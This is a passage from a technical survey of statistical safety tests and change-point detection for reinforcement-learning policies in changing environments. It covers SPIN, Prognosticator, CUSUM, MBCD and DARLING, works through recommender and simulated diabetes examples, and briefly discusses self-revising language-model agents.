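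Several papers from 2026 apply such tests to language-model agents that revise their own instructions or tools. These agents often keep any change that raises their score on a small set of problems, and may repeat this hundreds of times with the same set. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) replaces this rule with a bet. The old and new versions attempt the same problems. The test starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 for each problem that only the new version solves and by 0.5 for each that only the old version solves, and ignores the rest. The agent adopts the change if the stake reaches 20, the threshold for a 5% error rate.

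Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. A test planned in advance for exactly five such problems would need only five wins, which happen by chance about 3% of the time. Eight are needed here because the test can be stopped at any point.

In experiments with small language models and no real improvement available, the usual rule adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of these were not improvements. The betting test adopted almost none. Its 5% limit applies to each proposed change separately, so the risk over a whole run can exceed 5%.

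In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) limit the expected share of accepted changes over the whole run that cause an unacceptable loss, so one bad change among 20 counts less than one among two. Each test uses up part of an error budget, and each accepted change makes later tests easier to pass. In the simplest version, with a limit of 10% and 20 planned rounds, the first change is accepted only if the stake reaches 200. If it is accepted, the second needs a stake of only 100. This method suits a company that makes many small updates better than it suits a patient, because a single wrong switch could badly harm the patient.

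The method also corrects for reused data. The more likely a problem is to have appeared in an earlier test, the better the new version has to do on it. The user sets the size of this correction, which must be at least as large as the bias from reuse for the guarantee to hold. Across three sets of problems and two language models, an average of 46% of the changes accepted under the usual rule were not improvements, compared with 3% under the new method.

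None of these tests forecasts a trend. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) adds a partial safeguard against drift, borrowed from SPIN. The old and new versions of an agent work on the same tasks at the same time, and the new version replaces the old one only if a lower bound on the difference in their scores is high enough. The permitted error rate shrinks with each proposed change, so the total stays limited however many changes are proposed. If a wild bootstrap test finds a trend in the old version's scores, the method subtracts the margin for noise a second time.

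Sengupta calls this extra margin a heuristic and does not prove that the combination is safe. The main software-engineering experiments omitted this part of the system because it took too long to run. The size of the extra margin does not depend on how quickly the new policy might fall behind the old one. Running both policies at once, however, shows their current difference directly, without importance sampling. A website can do this by dividing its visitors between the two policies, but a patient cannot follow two insulin policies on the same day.

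## Failure rates and gains in simulated recommendation and diabetes treatment

Chandak and colleagues tested Prognosticator and SPIN only in simulation, mainly on an online recommender system and a diabetes patient, and they controlled how fast each environment changed. A simulation can test two insulin policies on the same patient over the same day, which is impossible with a real patient.

### The two simulators

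The recommender system repeatedly picks one of five items for a user. An item's reward represents the user's interest in it and varies in seasonal cycles. The simulator contains the true reward of every item at every moment, so the exact performance of any policy is known.

The diabetes patient comes from an open-source version of a type 1 diabetes simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Each episode is a day of 1,440 one-minute steps, and the policy sets the CF and CR in the insulin formula. To make the patient change over time, Chandak and colleagues let body parameters such as insulin sensitivity and the rate of glucose absorption oscillate between two configurations built into the simulator. These parameters enter nonlinear equations, so their exact effect on a policy's performance is unknown.

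In both simulators, a "speed" setting controls how fast the environment changes, with 0 meaning no change. The setting has no unit, so a speed of 2 can't be translated into weeks or months for a real patient.

### Prognosticator against methods that do not forecast

Chandak and colleagues compared Prognosticator with two other ways of adapting a policy. Online fine-tuning adjusts the current policy using only the newest batch of episodes. Follow-the-leader looks for the policy that would have done best over all past episodes, weighting them all equally.

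The experiments measured regret, the total shortfall from the best achievable performance. That best is unknown for the diabetes patient, so regret there was measured against the highest return that any compared algorithm got each day.

On the recommender system, all the methods performed about equally well at speed 0. As the speed rose, regret grew quickly for the two competing methods. It grew more for follow-the-leader because that method kept optimizing for interests the user no longer had. Both versions of Prognosticator performed better. The results were similar in a third simulator, where an agent has to reach a moving goal within 15 steps.

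On the simulated diabetes patient, only the weighted version of Prognosticator did well. Fine-tuning did poorly at every speed of change because it discards so much data. The unweighted version did poorly because the importance weights varied enormously, which Chandak and colleagues attribute to the continuous choice of doses.

As a rough calculation, suppose a policy draws CF and CR each morning from normal distributions. If the candidate's averages both differ from the behavior policy's by one standard deviation, the average squared importance weight is e², or about 7. At two standard deviations, it is e⁸, or about 3,000. By the rule of thumb used earlier, 3,000 recorded days would then provide about as much information about the candidate as one day of using it. The weighted regression is less affected because it gives little weight to days with settings the candidate would rarely choose.

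### How often SPIN chose a worse policy

Chandak and colleagues reported only the best settings of each algorithm when they tested Prognosticator and its rivals. When they tested SPIN, they drew 1,000 combinations of settings for each algorithm, at each speed and in each simulator, and reported averages over all of them. They ran each combination ten times on the recommender system and once on the slower diabetes simulator. The number of Fourier terms varied between combinations, so in some runs SPIN could not represent the true trend. The safety level was 95%, so a policy worse than the baseline should be in use at most 5% of the time.

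The main comparison was with a safety test that assumes stationarity, like the 2015 method. The table shows how often each method used a policy worse than the baseline on the recommender system.

| Violations of the safety requirement | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, half the episodes held out for testing | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| SPIN, a quarter held out | 0.0% | 3.6% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
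| SPIN, three quarters held out | 0.0% | 4.6% | 6.5% | 7.0% |
| SPIN, searching for the highest forecast instead of the highest lower bound | 0.2% | 4.9% | 6.3% | 7.1% |
| Forecast with no safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Safety test that assumes stationarity | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |

The safety test clearly matters, because without it the forecasting method used a worse policy almost 40% of the time once the environment was changing. The search's objective matters much less, since the results in the fourth row are close to those in the first.

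SPIN's failure rates are above 5% at speeds 2 and 3. The 6.6% rate at speed 3 is probably not due to chance, because its standard error is at most 0.8 points even if each of the 1,000 combinations counts as a single observation.

If SPIN's two bounds work as designed and forecast errors are independent and normally distributed, a candidate no better than the baseline should pass only about 0.3% of the time. The observed rate of 5% to 7% is much higher, which suggests that many intervals missed the true value, even though the rate is close to the target. A likely cause is that the forecasts modeled the trend incorrectly, because they sometimes had too few Fourier terms by design. Reused test data and small samples may also have contributed.

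The results for different splits fit this explanation. Holding out more episodes for testing raised the violation rate slightly, whereas extra test data should help if the trend is right. If the trend is wrong, more data only narrows the interval around the wrong forecast. (The smaller training set may also have produced worse candidates.)

The percentages include the time when the baseline stayed in use, which always counts as safe. For example, if SPIN had used a new policy a third of the time, a 6.6% violation rate would mean the new policy was worse than the baseline for about 20% of the time it was in use.

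### What the safety cost

These are the average improvements over the baseline in the same experiments, on a normalized scale:

| Gain over the baseline policy | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, half the episodes held out for testing | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| SPIN, a quarter held out | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| SPIN, three quarters held out | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
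| SPIN, searching for the highest forecast | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Forecast with no safety test | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Safety test that assumes stationarity | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

When the environment did not change, SPIN gained about a quarter less than the stationary test (0.62 against 0.85) because it fitted a trend where there was none. When the environment changed, SPIN gained more than twice as much as the stationary test, and its safety test barely reduced its gains. At speeds 1 and 2, SPIN even gained more than the version without a safety test, which lost much of its improvement by using bad policies.

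The recommender's baseline policy leaves a lot of room for improvement, which probably helps explain the zeros at speed 0. It picks each item with a probability proportional to that item's initial reward, although Chandak and colleagues call it near-optimal for the first episode. If the five items had rewards of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, this policy would average 3.67, while always picking the best item would give 5. With fixed rewards, almost any shift toward the items with higher rewards is an improvement. A baseline closer to the optimum would be harder to beat, and mistakes would be more likely.

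For the simulated diabetes patient, SPIN and the stationary test achieved similar gains, but only SPIN kept its failure rate near 5%. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the stationary test sometimes found better policies than SPIN did but lost the benefit by also adopting worse ones.

### Why slow drift misled the stationary test

The stationary test failed most often at speed 1, the slowest nonzero speed, where it failed 19.8% of the time, compared with 11.9% at speed 3. Chandak and colleagues explain that fast change makes the test's estimates too uncertain to justify switching policies.

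Suppose an analyst has 100 daily estimates of a candidate's lead over the baseline, with a noise standard deviation of 10. In the slow case, the lead falls steadily from 10 points to −2. In the fast case, it swings back and forth several times between 44 and −36. The average lead is 4 points in both. The stationary test treats the drift as extra noise, which gives these results for a 95% lower bound:

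| | Standard deviation of the estimates | Lead needed to pass | Average lead | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drift | 10.6 | 1.7 | 4 | Switch |
| Fast drift | 30 | 4.9 | 4 | Keep the baseline |

In the slow case the test approves a candidate that has already fallen behind and is still getting worse.

Fast drift provides this protection by accident, and the protection disappears as data accumulate. With 200 days of the same swings, the lead needed falls to 3.5 points and the candidate passes. The order of the failure rates at speeds 1 to 3 therefore probably depends on the length of the record. Slow enough drift must also be harmless, since the failure rate was zero at speed 0. Chandak and colleagues tested only three nonzero speeds, so they could not show which speed causes the most failures.

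The finding also seems specific to tests that assume stationarity. In the same experiment, the forecasting method without a test failed about equally often at all three nonzero speeds, and SPIN failed slightly more often as the speed rose. In the Prognosticator experiments, both competing methods had more regret when drift was faster. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes the danger as arising when the environment changes faster than the agent can adapt, and restricts the agent's actions during those periods. The two results are compatible, because slow change can cause a statistical test to give the wrong result, while fast change leaves the agent too little time to adapt its policy.

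A violation rate also doesn't measure the size of the loss. In the example, the slow-drift candidate is 2 points behind on the day of the switch, while the fast-drift candidate is sometimes 36 points behind. The stationary test's average gain was higher at speed 1 than at speed 3, despite the extra violations. The experiments support the claim that slow drift makes a stationary test wrong more often, but they don't show that slow drift causes more harm.

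### Limits of the experiments

The drift in both simulators suits SPIN because seasonal interests and oscillating body parameters repeat, like the waves in its Fourier basis. Other drift may not repeat. For example, a patient who slowly gains weight may never return to an earlier condition. But oscillation may also make it harder to choose the right settings, because the doctor's initial settings become nearly optimal again whenever the patient returns to the starting configuration, and SPIN must then drop the settings that rightly replaced them in the meantime.

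Chandak and colleagues measured the violation rate for diabetes indirectly, because they could not tell from a single day's return, which is partly luck, whether a particular policy was worse. For each day, they compared the average return of all the runs that had switched with the average return under the baseline. If the switched runs had the lower average, they counted all of them as violations.

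This can hide failures or overstate them. Suppose 300 of 1,000 runs have switched, and the new policy is 10 points worse in 100 of them and 10 points better in the other 200. The average is higher than the baseline's, so the day counts as having no violations, although the true rate is 10%. If the new policy were worse in 200 runs and better in 100, the recorded rate would be 30%, although the true rate would be 20%. The recommender results don't have this problem, so they deserve more trust.

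The experiments don't compare SPIN with a safety test that uses only recent episodes, so it is unclear how much of SPIN's advantage comes from extrapolation. The ARIMA comparison also left out an obvious competitor. Chandak and colleagues urge caution in quoting their results because simulated drift may not resemble drift in the physical world.

### Later comparisons and field use

Later studies have tested Prognosticator, with mixed results. *Lifelong Hyper-Policy Optimization with Multiple Importance Sampling Regularization* (2021) ran its authors' code on a simulated dam, where a policy decides each day how much water to release. The penalties grow with flooding and unmet demand, and rainfall follows one of three yearly profiles. The study's own method, POLIS, learns a rule that changes the policy's parameters over time. These are the average returns in thousands, where closer to zero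 is better:

| | Profile 1 | Profile 2 | Profile 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLIS | −2.2 | −1.5 | −3.2 |
| Fixed policy, retrained every 50 days | −2.2 | −1.5 | −3.2 |
| Online fine-tuning | −5.1 | −1.4 | −4.1 |
| Prognosticator, unweighted | −2.6 | −5.2 | −3.8 |
| Prognosticator, weighted | −5.5 | −8.5 | −8.4 |

The weighted version, which had done best on diabetes, came last on every profile, and simple retraining beat both versions. But each average covers only three runs, and the weighted version's standard deviation on the second profile was 9.7, larger than its average. The dam also changes at every step, while Prognosticator is designed for change only between episodes. The order was different on historical euro–dollar exchange rates from 2017 to 2020, where Prognosticator and fine-tuning did better than POLIS, which did better than the retrained policy.

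Lee and colleagues tested the unweighted version of Prognosticator on three simulated robots whose desired direction of movement followed a sine wave at five speeds. It beat fine-tuning in 10 of the 15 cases, mostly by small margins. Their own method, which forecasts the changing parameter and plans with a learned model, beat Prognosticator, fine-tuning and follow-the-leader in 13 of the 15, but it had the advantage of observing that parameter. When real data series drove the change instead of a sine wave, Prognosticator did clearly worse than fine-tuning on one robot (105 against 119 on one series, 81 against 131 on the other) and better on another.

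In the seasonal simulations of Shimizu and colleagues, Prognosticator's policy for one of the eight seasons was worse than the policies from methods that ignore time. Chandak and colleagues later found that Prognosticator's weighted forecasts were poor on their own diabetes simulator, because forecasts with too few Fourier terms missed the trend and those with too many fitted the noise.

All of these studies concern Prognosticator's forecasts or policies, not SPIN's safety test. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of SPIN's failure rates or publicly reported a hospital or company using the test on real patients or customers. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) mentions the forecasting approach as an extension of Seldonian algorithms. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses forecasts for safety,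 with guarantees that depend on how well calibrated the forecasts are. But it defines safety as keeping enough distance from nearby objects, not as outperforming a baseline policy, so its results can't confirm or contradict SPIN's.

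## Sudden changes and change-point detection

SPIN's simulated patient and shopper changed gradually, but real environments can also change abruptly. A patient may start taking steroids, which raise blood sugar, or a robot may break a leg, and a policy that worked before the change may then fail. A change point is the moment when such an abrupt change happens.

Suppose a candidate policy's performance is 1 for 90 episodes and 0 for the next ten, with no noise in the estimates. Its performance in episode 101 will be 0 again. These are the forecasts:

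| Method | Forecast for episode 101 |
|---|---|
| Mean of all 100 episodes | 0.90 |
| Straight line | 0.63 |
| Mean of the last 20 | 0.50 |
| Parabola | 0.26 |
| Mean of the last ten | 0 |

The wild bootstrap uses a standard error of about 0.09 for the straight line, so an interval of two standard errors on each side runs from about 0.46 to 0.80. The true value is far outside that interval. If the baseline policy scores a steady 0.3, the ruined candidate passes the safety test. The line's forecast stays above 0.3 until the candidate has had 24 bad episodes.

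A sudden change can distort forecasts long after it happens. Suppose the baseline policy's performance fell from 1 to 0.5 halfway through a record of 180 episodes. A line fitted to this record slopes downward, so it forecasts 0.37 for the next episode, with an upper bound of about 0.40. A candidate policy that scores a steady 0.45 would therefore replace the baseline, even though the baseline now scores 0.5.

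Chandak and colleagues warn that SPIN's behavior "is not ensured to be safe" when there are jumps or breaks. The same restriction applies to Prognosticator. Shimizu and colleagues class it as a method for abrupt change because they view its data as a series of periods, each with a constant environment, but its forecast still relies on performance following a smooth trend across those periods.

### Jumps before and after the decision

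If the jump happened before the decision to switch, the records contain some evidence of it. In the example, anyone can see from the last ten episodes that something went wrong. Noticing a jump quickly is difficult when the data are noisy.

No test of past data can reveal a jump that happens after the decision. Protecting against such jumps requires knowing how often they happen and how much harm they do. Suppose the chance of a jump is 1% a day, and a new policy runs for eight days before the next review. Even if the policy is certainly better than the baseline today, there is a 7.7% chance of a jump before that review. If most jumps would make the policy worse than the baseline, this risk alone can use up an error allowance of 5%. Reviewing the policy every two days would cut the chance of a jump between reviews to 2%.

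### A running score for evidence of change

The classic way to detect a jump is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It compares two explanations for each new observation: that nothing has changed, and that a particular change has happened. Let p₀ be the probability of the observation under the first explanation and p₁ its probability under the second. The score W starts at 0 and changes with every observation:

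Lₜ = log(p₁ / p₀)

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Lₜ)

The detector resets W to 0 whenever it would become negative and raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold h. L is negative on average before the change, so W keeps returning to 0, and positive on average afterward, so W climbs. Without the reset, a long good period would build up a large negative score, which evidence of a change would first have to cancel.

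Suppose a patient's daily returns vary normally around 90 with a standard deviation of 10, and the change to detect is a fall to 70. Then L works out as (80 − return)/5. In this record, the fall happens after day 4:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 88 | 95 | 76 | 91 | 72 | 65 | 78 | 70 |
| L | −1.6 | −3.0 | 0.8 | −2.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
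| W | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 7.0 |

With a threshold of 6.9, the alarm comes on day 8, the fourth day after the change. The poor result on day 3 does not cause a false alarm because a good day follows it.

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, use two classic results to describe this trade. If h = |log α|, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1/α observations when nothing changes. The worst-case average delay is approximately

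|log α| / D

where D is the average value of L after the change, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. No detector with the same false alarm rate has a shorter worst-case delay in the limit of very rare false alarms. For normal noise, D is the square of the drop divided by twice the variance, so a drop half as large takes four times as long to detect.

α is the rate of false alarms per observation, not the probability of one over a whole treatment. With h = 6.9, the guarantee is at most one false alarm per 1,000 days on average. The chance of a false alarm within n days is at most n·e⁻ʰ, which is 37% for a year. Lowering that limit to 1% requires a threshold of 10.5, which increases the delay from 3.5 to 5.3 days. A detector can therefore make false alarms rare with little added delay when the change is large compared with the noise.

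### Which numbers to monitor

A safety test for a candidate policy uses importance-weighted returns, so it seems natural to monitor these. In the earlier example with two insulin settings, the weighted estimates had a standard deviation of about 73. These are the approximate delays, in days, for different falls in performance:

| Average wait for a false alarm, at least | Recorded returns, fall of 20 | Recorded returns, fall of 10 | Weighted returns, fall of 20 |
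|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 2.3 | 9 | 123 |
| 1,000 days | 3.5 | 14 | 185 |
| 10,000 days | 4.6 | 18 | 246 |

Weighting increases the detection delay from a few days to six months. The false alarm rates for the last column are also unreliable, because the calculation assumes that the weighted returns are normally distributed, which they are not. The doubly robust estimator with a rough reward model lowers the standard deviation to about 17.5 and the delay in the middle row to about 11 days.

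Monitoring the recorded returns is faster, but it can miss changes that affect the candidate policy's performance. Suppose the average return under setting A falls from 90 to 70 while the average under setting B rises from 90 to 110. The behavior policy uses each setting half the time, so its average return is still 90. The candidate uses A 90% of the time, so its average falls to 74. A separate CUSUM for each setting would detect the fall in A after about 3.5 days on which the patient used A, or about a week in total.

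*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) extends this idea to problems with many states. It monitors the average reward of every action in every state at every step of the episode, along with the probability of every possible next state. With 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, there are 800 rewards and 16,000 transition probabilities. Dividing the false alarm rate equally among them adds only log(16,800) ≈ 9.7 to the threshold. Getting data for all of them is harder, because a good policy seldom takes actions that look bad. DARLING therefore runs a probing episode at regular intervals, in which it picks every action at random.

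Random probing is acceptable for film recommendations, but a clinic can't give random insulin doses. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) avoids probing in the special case of controllers that learn how a system responds and then hold its output at a target. An ideal controller leaves only unpredictable noise in the output, so a persistent excess over that noise signals a change. The controller still explores in a block after each restart, and the method covers only changes that show up in the output during normal use.

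### A detector that keeps a library of policies

CUSUM requires knowing in advance what the environment will look like after the change, which is rarely possible. Alegre and colleagues address this with an algorithm called MBCD (Model-Based RL Context Detection). It trains neural networks to predict the next state and reward, with a separate set of networks and a separate policy for each kind of environment encountered so far. At each step, it updates a CUSUM score for every known environment and one more for an unknown environment. The score for the unknown environment measures how well the observations fit an alternative that differs from the current model's predictions by a chosen number of standard deviations.

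If a known environment's score passes the threshold, MBCD brings back the policy it learned there. If the score for an unknown environment passes it, MBCD starts a new model and continues with a copy of the current policy, which it then retrains.

Alegre and colleagues tested MBCD on a simulated running robot that faced headwinds, faulty joints and new target speeds. They set h to 100, which corresponds to a false alarm rate of about 10⁻⁴³, and still detected changes within a few steps. A robot's state contains many measurements, so each step can provide a lot of evidence. In the insulin example, with one return a day and a fall of 20 points, detection at the same threshold would take 50 days. A clinic could shorten this delay by monitoring glucose readings during the day instead of one score at the end.

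MBCD did not treat wind as a new environment. The wind hardly changed how the robot's state evolved, and the old policy kept working with little loss. When the environment changed every 25 steps after an initial training period, MBCD's total reward stayed close to that of an ideal agent that knew the best policies and detected every change immediately.

The theory behind MBCD guarantees few false alarms and a short delay in detecting a change when the models before and after the change are known. But MBCD has to learn these models, so it waits for a warm-up period in each new environment before it calculates the scores. Alegre and colleagues consider some warm-up period unavoidable, because no method can handle an environment that may change arbitrarily fast. The theory does not guarantee that the next policy will perform better than the old one. In the experiments, MBCD's performance dropped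 temporarily when it first encountered a new environment.

### Testing old records for a change

A hospital with a complete set of records can check whether they contain a change point and which part is safe to use. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) develops a test for this. The test examines the optimal Q-function, which gives the expected total reward for taking an action in a state and acting optimally afterward. The best policy stays the same as long as this function does not change.

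The test works as follows:

1. For each possible change point u, estimate the Q-function once from the data before u and once from the data after it.
2. Measure the difference between the two estimates, either as an average over the recorded states and actions or as the largest difference anywhere. Give less weight to values of u near the ends of the record, where one of the estimates rests on few data.
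3. Take the largest result over all values of u.
4. Multiply the prediction errors by random normal numbers 2,000 times to see how large this result would be by chance. This bootstrap is a relative of the one in SPIN.

To find the most recent change, they apply the test to a short stretch at the end of the record and lengthen the stretch until the test rejects stationarity. They then learn a policy from the longest stretch that passed.

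The test skips change points in the first and last 10% of the record because it cannot estimate the Q-function well from so little data. In the example at the start of the section, the candidate failed in the last ten of 100 episodes, so the jump falls in the skipped part. The test might still detect the change, since a split just before episode 90 would put mostly bad episodes on one side. But the theorem that guarantees detection does not cover this case, even though recent jumps are the most dangerous kind for decisions about the future.

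In simulations with 25 or 100 subjects and 100 time points, the test's false alarm rate stayed near the chosen 5%. The test detected changes more often with more subjects, and it detected abrupt changes more often than gradual ones. Li and colleagues then simulated 200 subjects whose environment changed about every 50 steps. Policies learned from the data after the latest detected change earned much more reward than policies learned from all the data, and about as much as policies learned with knowledge of the true change points.

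They also applied the method to the Intern Health Study, in which an app sends medical interns messages that encourage physical activity. In some specialties, allowing for change improved the estimated result by about 100 steps per intern per day. The test can pool data from many interns, but a doctor treating one patient has to rely on a long record for that patient.

### Learning a policy for each period

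Several methods assume that the environment is piecewise stationary, meaning that it stays constant between change points. *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (2018) uses a simple change detector for bandit problems. Its algorithm monitors the average reward of the option it is using and restarts learning when that average shifts.

Hong, Kveton and colleagues (2020), in *Non-Stationary Off-Policy Optimization*, start from logged data instead. For each round, they compare the average rewards in the w rounds before it and the w rounds after it. They mark the round with the largest difference as a change point, ignore every round within 2w of it, and repeat until no remaining difference exceeds a threshold c. Then they use importance sampling to learn a separate policy for each period.

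With rewards between 0 and 1, T rounds and a permitted error probability δ, their theorem requires

Δ/2 ≥ c ≥ √( 2 log(8T/δ) / w )

where Δ is the smallest jump in the behavior policy's average reward. Each period must also last longer than 4w. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method then assigns at most w rounds per period to the wrong period.

These conditions suit websites better than patients. For a year of daily records and δ = 5%, the conditions require a window of 88 days and periods of more than 352 days, even for a jump across the whole range of rewards. The condition on Δ also rules out changes like the one in the two-setting example, where the behavior policy's average stayed at 90 while the candidate's performance fell.

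Hong and colleagues bound how far the learned policies fall short of the best possible ones over the time covered by the logs, assuming that the right policy runs in each period. In live use nobody knows the current period, so an online algorithm switches among the learned policies according to their recent rewards. The paper also bounds this algorithm's regret when the new data go through the same sequence of conditions as the logged data, and adds a correction for a different sequence. However, the method learns no separate policy for a condition that never occurred in the logs.

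They tested two versions. One used the detector above, and the other used a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the environment moves among a few recurring conditions and estimates which one applies at each moment. The hidden Markov version has no comparable guarantee, but it did better. The second and third columns show click rates, on a relative scale, in a simulation built from Yahoo news data:

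| | Artificial data, average reward | Yahoo, same six days | Yahoo, next four days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, one policy | 0.545 | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| Doubly robust, one policy | 0.550 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| Change-point detector | 0.601 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Hidden Markov model | 0.621 | 1.25 | 1.24 |

The single policies in this comparison stayed fixed, while the other two methods could respond to new clicks, so some of the gain may come from adapting online rather than from dividing the old data well. For the 4,000-round window used on the artificial data, the theorem requires more than 16,000 rounds between changes, but the environment changed every 10,000. The method still worked, which suggests that the requirement is stricter than necessary.

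DARLING learns online, running an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm between alarms and restarting it from scratch after each one. Gerogiannis and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √(S·A·H³·N·T), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode, N the number of changes and T the number of episodes. DARLING matches this rate up to logarithmic factors if changes are far enough apart and the agent can reach the states where they occur.

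Gerogiannis and colleagues also found an error in the proof for MASTER, the leading earlier algorithm that needs no advance knowledge of the changes. MASTER checks for violations of its own regret bounds instead of monitoring the environment directly. They calculated that its detector would need at least 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes before it could raise an alarm, so a detector with a theoretical regret guarantee may never respond in practice.

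The guarantees of these methods differ from SPIN's:

| Method | What the theory guarantees | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Alegre and colleagues | Rare false alarms and a short delay | Known models before and after the change |
| Li and colleagues | The chosen false alarm rate, and detection of large enough changes | Large samples, no change near the ends of the record |
| Hong and colleagues | Nearly the best policies for the logged period, then low regret | Jumps visible in the average reward, similar conditions later |
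| Gerogiannis and colleagues | Nearly the lowest possible regret | Changes far apart, relevant states reachable |
| Chandak and colleagues (SPIN) | A policy no worse than the baseline | Smooth performance, large samples |

Only SPIN guarantees improvement over a baseline, and its guarantee excludes jumps.

### Adding a detector to a safety test

A clinic could combine a detector with SPIN's safety test in four steps:

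1. Monitor the returns and glucose readings for each setting in use.
2. After an alarm, stop using the candidate and return to the baseline policy.
3. Discard all data from before the alarm. The days just before it are tempting to keep, but alarms tend to follow unusually bad days, so those days may exaggerate the change.
4. Collect new data under the baseline, and switch again only when a candidate's lower bound is above the baseline's upper bound.

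The fourth step can take a long time. Suppose performance is constant after the jump, the candidate is 10 points better than the baseline, and the daily estimates have a standard deviation of 73 for the candidate and 10 for the baseline. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of error, the two bounds separate after about 265 days. A rough reward model that lowers the candidate's standard deviation to 17.5 shortens the wait to about 29 days. Fitting a straight line instead of an average makes both waits about four times as long. If jumps come every few months, the test may never approve a new policy.

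Reusing older data when a condition recurs can shorten the wait, as it does in MBCD's library. The test then also depends on identifying the condition correctly.

The permitted error has to cover more than the two bounds. At any review, a jump may have happened that the detector hasn't noticed yet. If the average delay is 3.5 days and jumps occur once every 200 days on average, this is the case at about 3.5/200 = 1.75% of reviews. If the new policy then runs for four days, there is another 2% chance of a jump during that time. Suppose the clinic counts both cases as failures:

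| Source of error | Share of the 5% |
|---|---|
| A jump before the review that the detector has not noticed | 1.75% |
| A jump while the new policy runs | 2% |
| Errors in the two bounds | 1.25% |

Each bound then has a 0.625% chance of error instead of 2.5%. Its margin grows by 27%, so the wait grows by about 60%, from 265 to 430 days or from 29 to 47 days. If the detector monitors the weighted returns and takes 185 days to detect a jump, more than half of all reviews would fall between a jump and its detection, and no choice of bounds could make up for that.

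Small jumps need separate treatment because they can go unnoticed for months. A fall of 5 points in the recorded returns takes about 55 days to detect. The clinic could count only larger jumps as failures and require the candidate to be ahead by an extra 5 points, or by 10 if the two policies could change in opposite directions. It would also have to use medical experience to estimate how often jumps occur, since one patient's record contains too few.

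Methods that aim for low regret can tolerate missed changes better than safety tests can. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) divides regret into the regret from forced exploration, the losses before each detection, and the regret from learning again afterward. It assumes the largest possible loss for false alarms and late detections, and shows that these events are rare enough to add little to regret on average. In a safety test, a late detection can itself be the failure, because a patient can receive the wrong dose even when average losses are low.

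Returning to the baseline always satisfies SPIN's guarantee, but it may be dangerous. If steroids have raised a patient's insulin needs, the doctor's original settings could now leave blood sugar far too high. The clinic should check the baseline against a fixed minimum after every alarm. This is much faster than testing a candidate, because the baseline is in use and its returns need no weighting. Ten days of returns with a standard deviation of 10 points give an average with a standard error of about 3 points. If the baseline falls below the minimum, a doctor has to choose new settings without waiting for SPIN's test.

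### Safe continual learning

In safe continual reinforcement learning, agents keep learning through a series of changes while obeying safety limits. These limits usually concern specific harms, such as collisions, so a new policy can obey them all and still perform worse than the one it replaced.

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, compared eight algorithms on simulated robots. Two of the robots lost legs and got them back while trying to run fast without breaking a speed limit. The third, a robot arm, had to push buttons and close drawers without tipping over a coffee mug. They told the algorithms when each change happened, so detection was perfect and immediate. These are some of the results, with total cost measuring the safety violations during training:

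| | Running robot, reward | Running robot, cost | Robot arm, success rate | Robot arm, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard algorithm | 2,079 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO, which limits violations | 1,536 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |

Safe EWC, one of two new algorithms in the paper, subtracts safety violations from the reward and resists changes to the parts of its neural network that mattered for earlier tasks. It violated the safety rule least on the running robot, but it mostly failed at the arm's task. CPO's violations rose sharply when the arm moved to a new task, even when it had done that task before and the safety rule had not changed. Coursey and colleagues conclude that current methods do not solve the problem. The algorithms received notice of every change as it happened, so faster detection alone would not have prevented these failures.

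Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, tries to tighten the safety limits before a change arrives. The method, LILAC+, divides the predicted speed of change by the agent's recent speed of adaptation and restricts the agent's actions if the ratio is above 1. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* argues that most existing methods have no explicit rule for recognizing when the environment is changing faster than the agent can safely adapt.

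LILAC+ can anticipate some jumps because it counts how often one traffic condition has followed another, but this works only for conditions that have occurred before. In a simulation of cars merging onto a highway, it had fewer safety violations than agents with fixed limits or no limits, and its reward stayed competitive. However, its detector could read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, while a real car would have to infer them from its sensors. The safety properties that Tomashevskiy derives also require accurate detection and forecasts, limited change over the planning period, and at least one safe action or fallback at every moment.

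## Forecasting when the policy itself changes the environment

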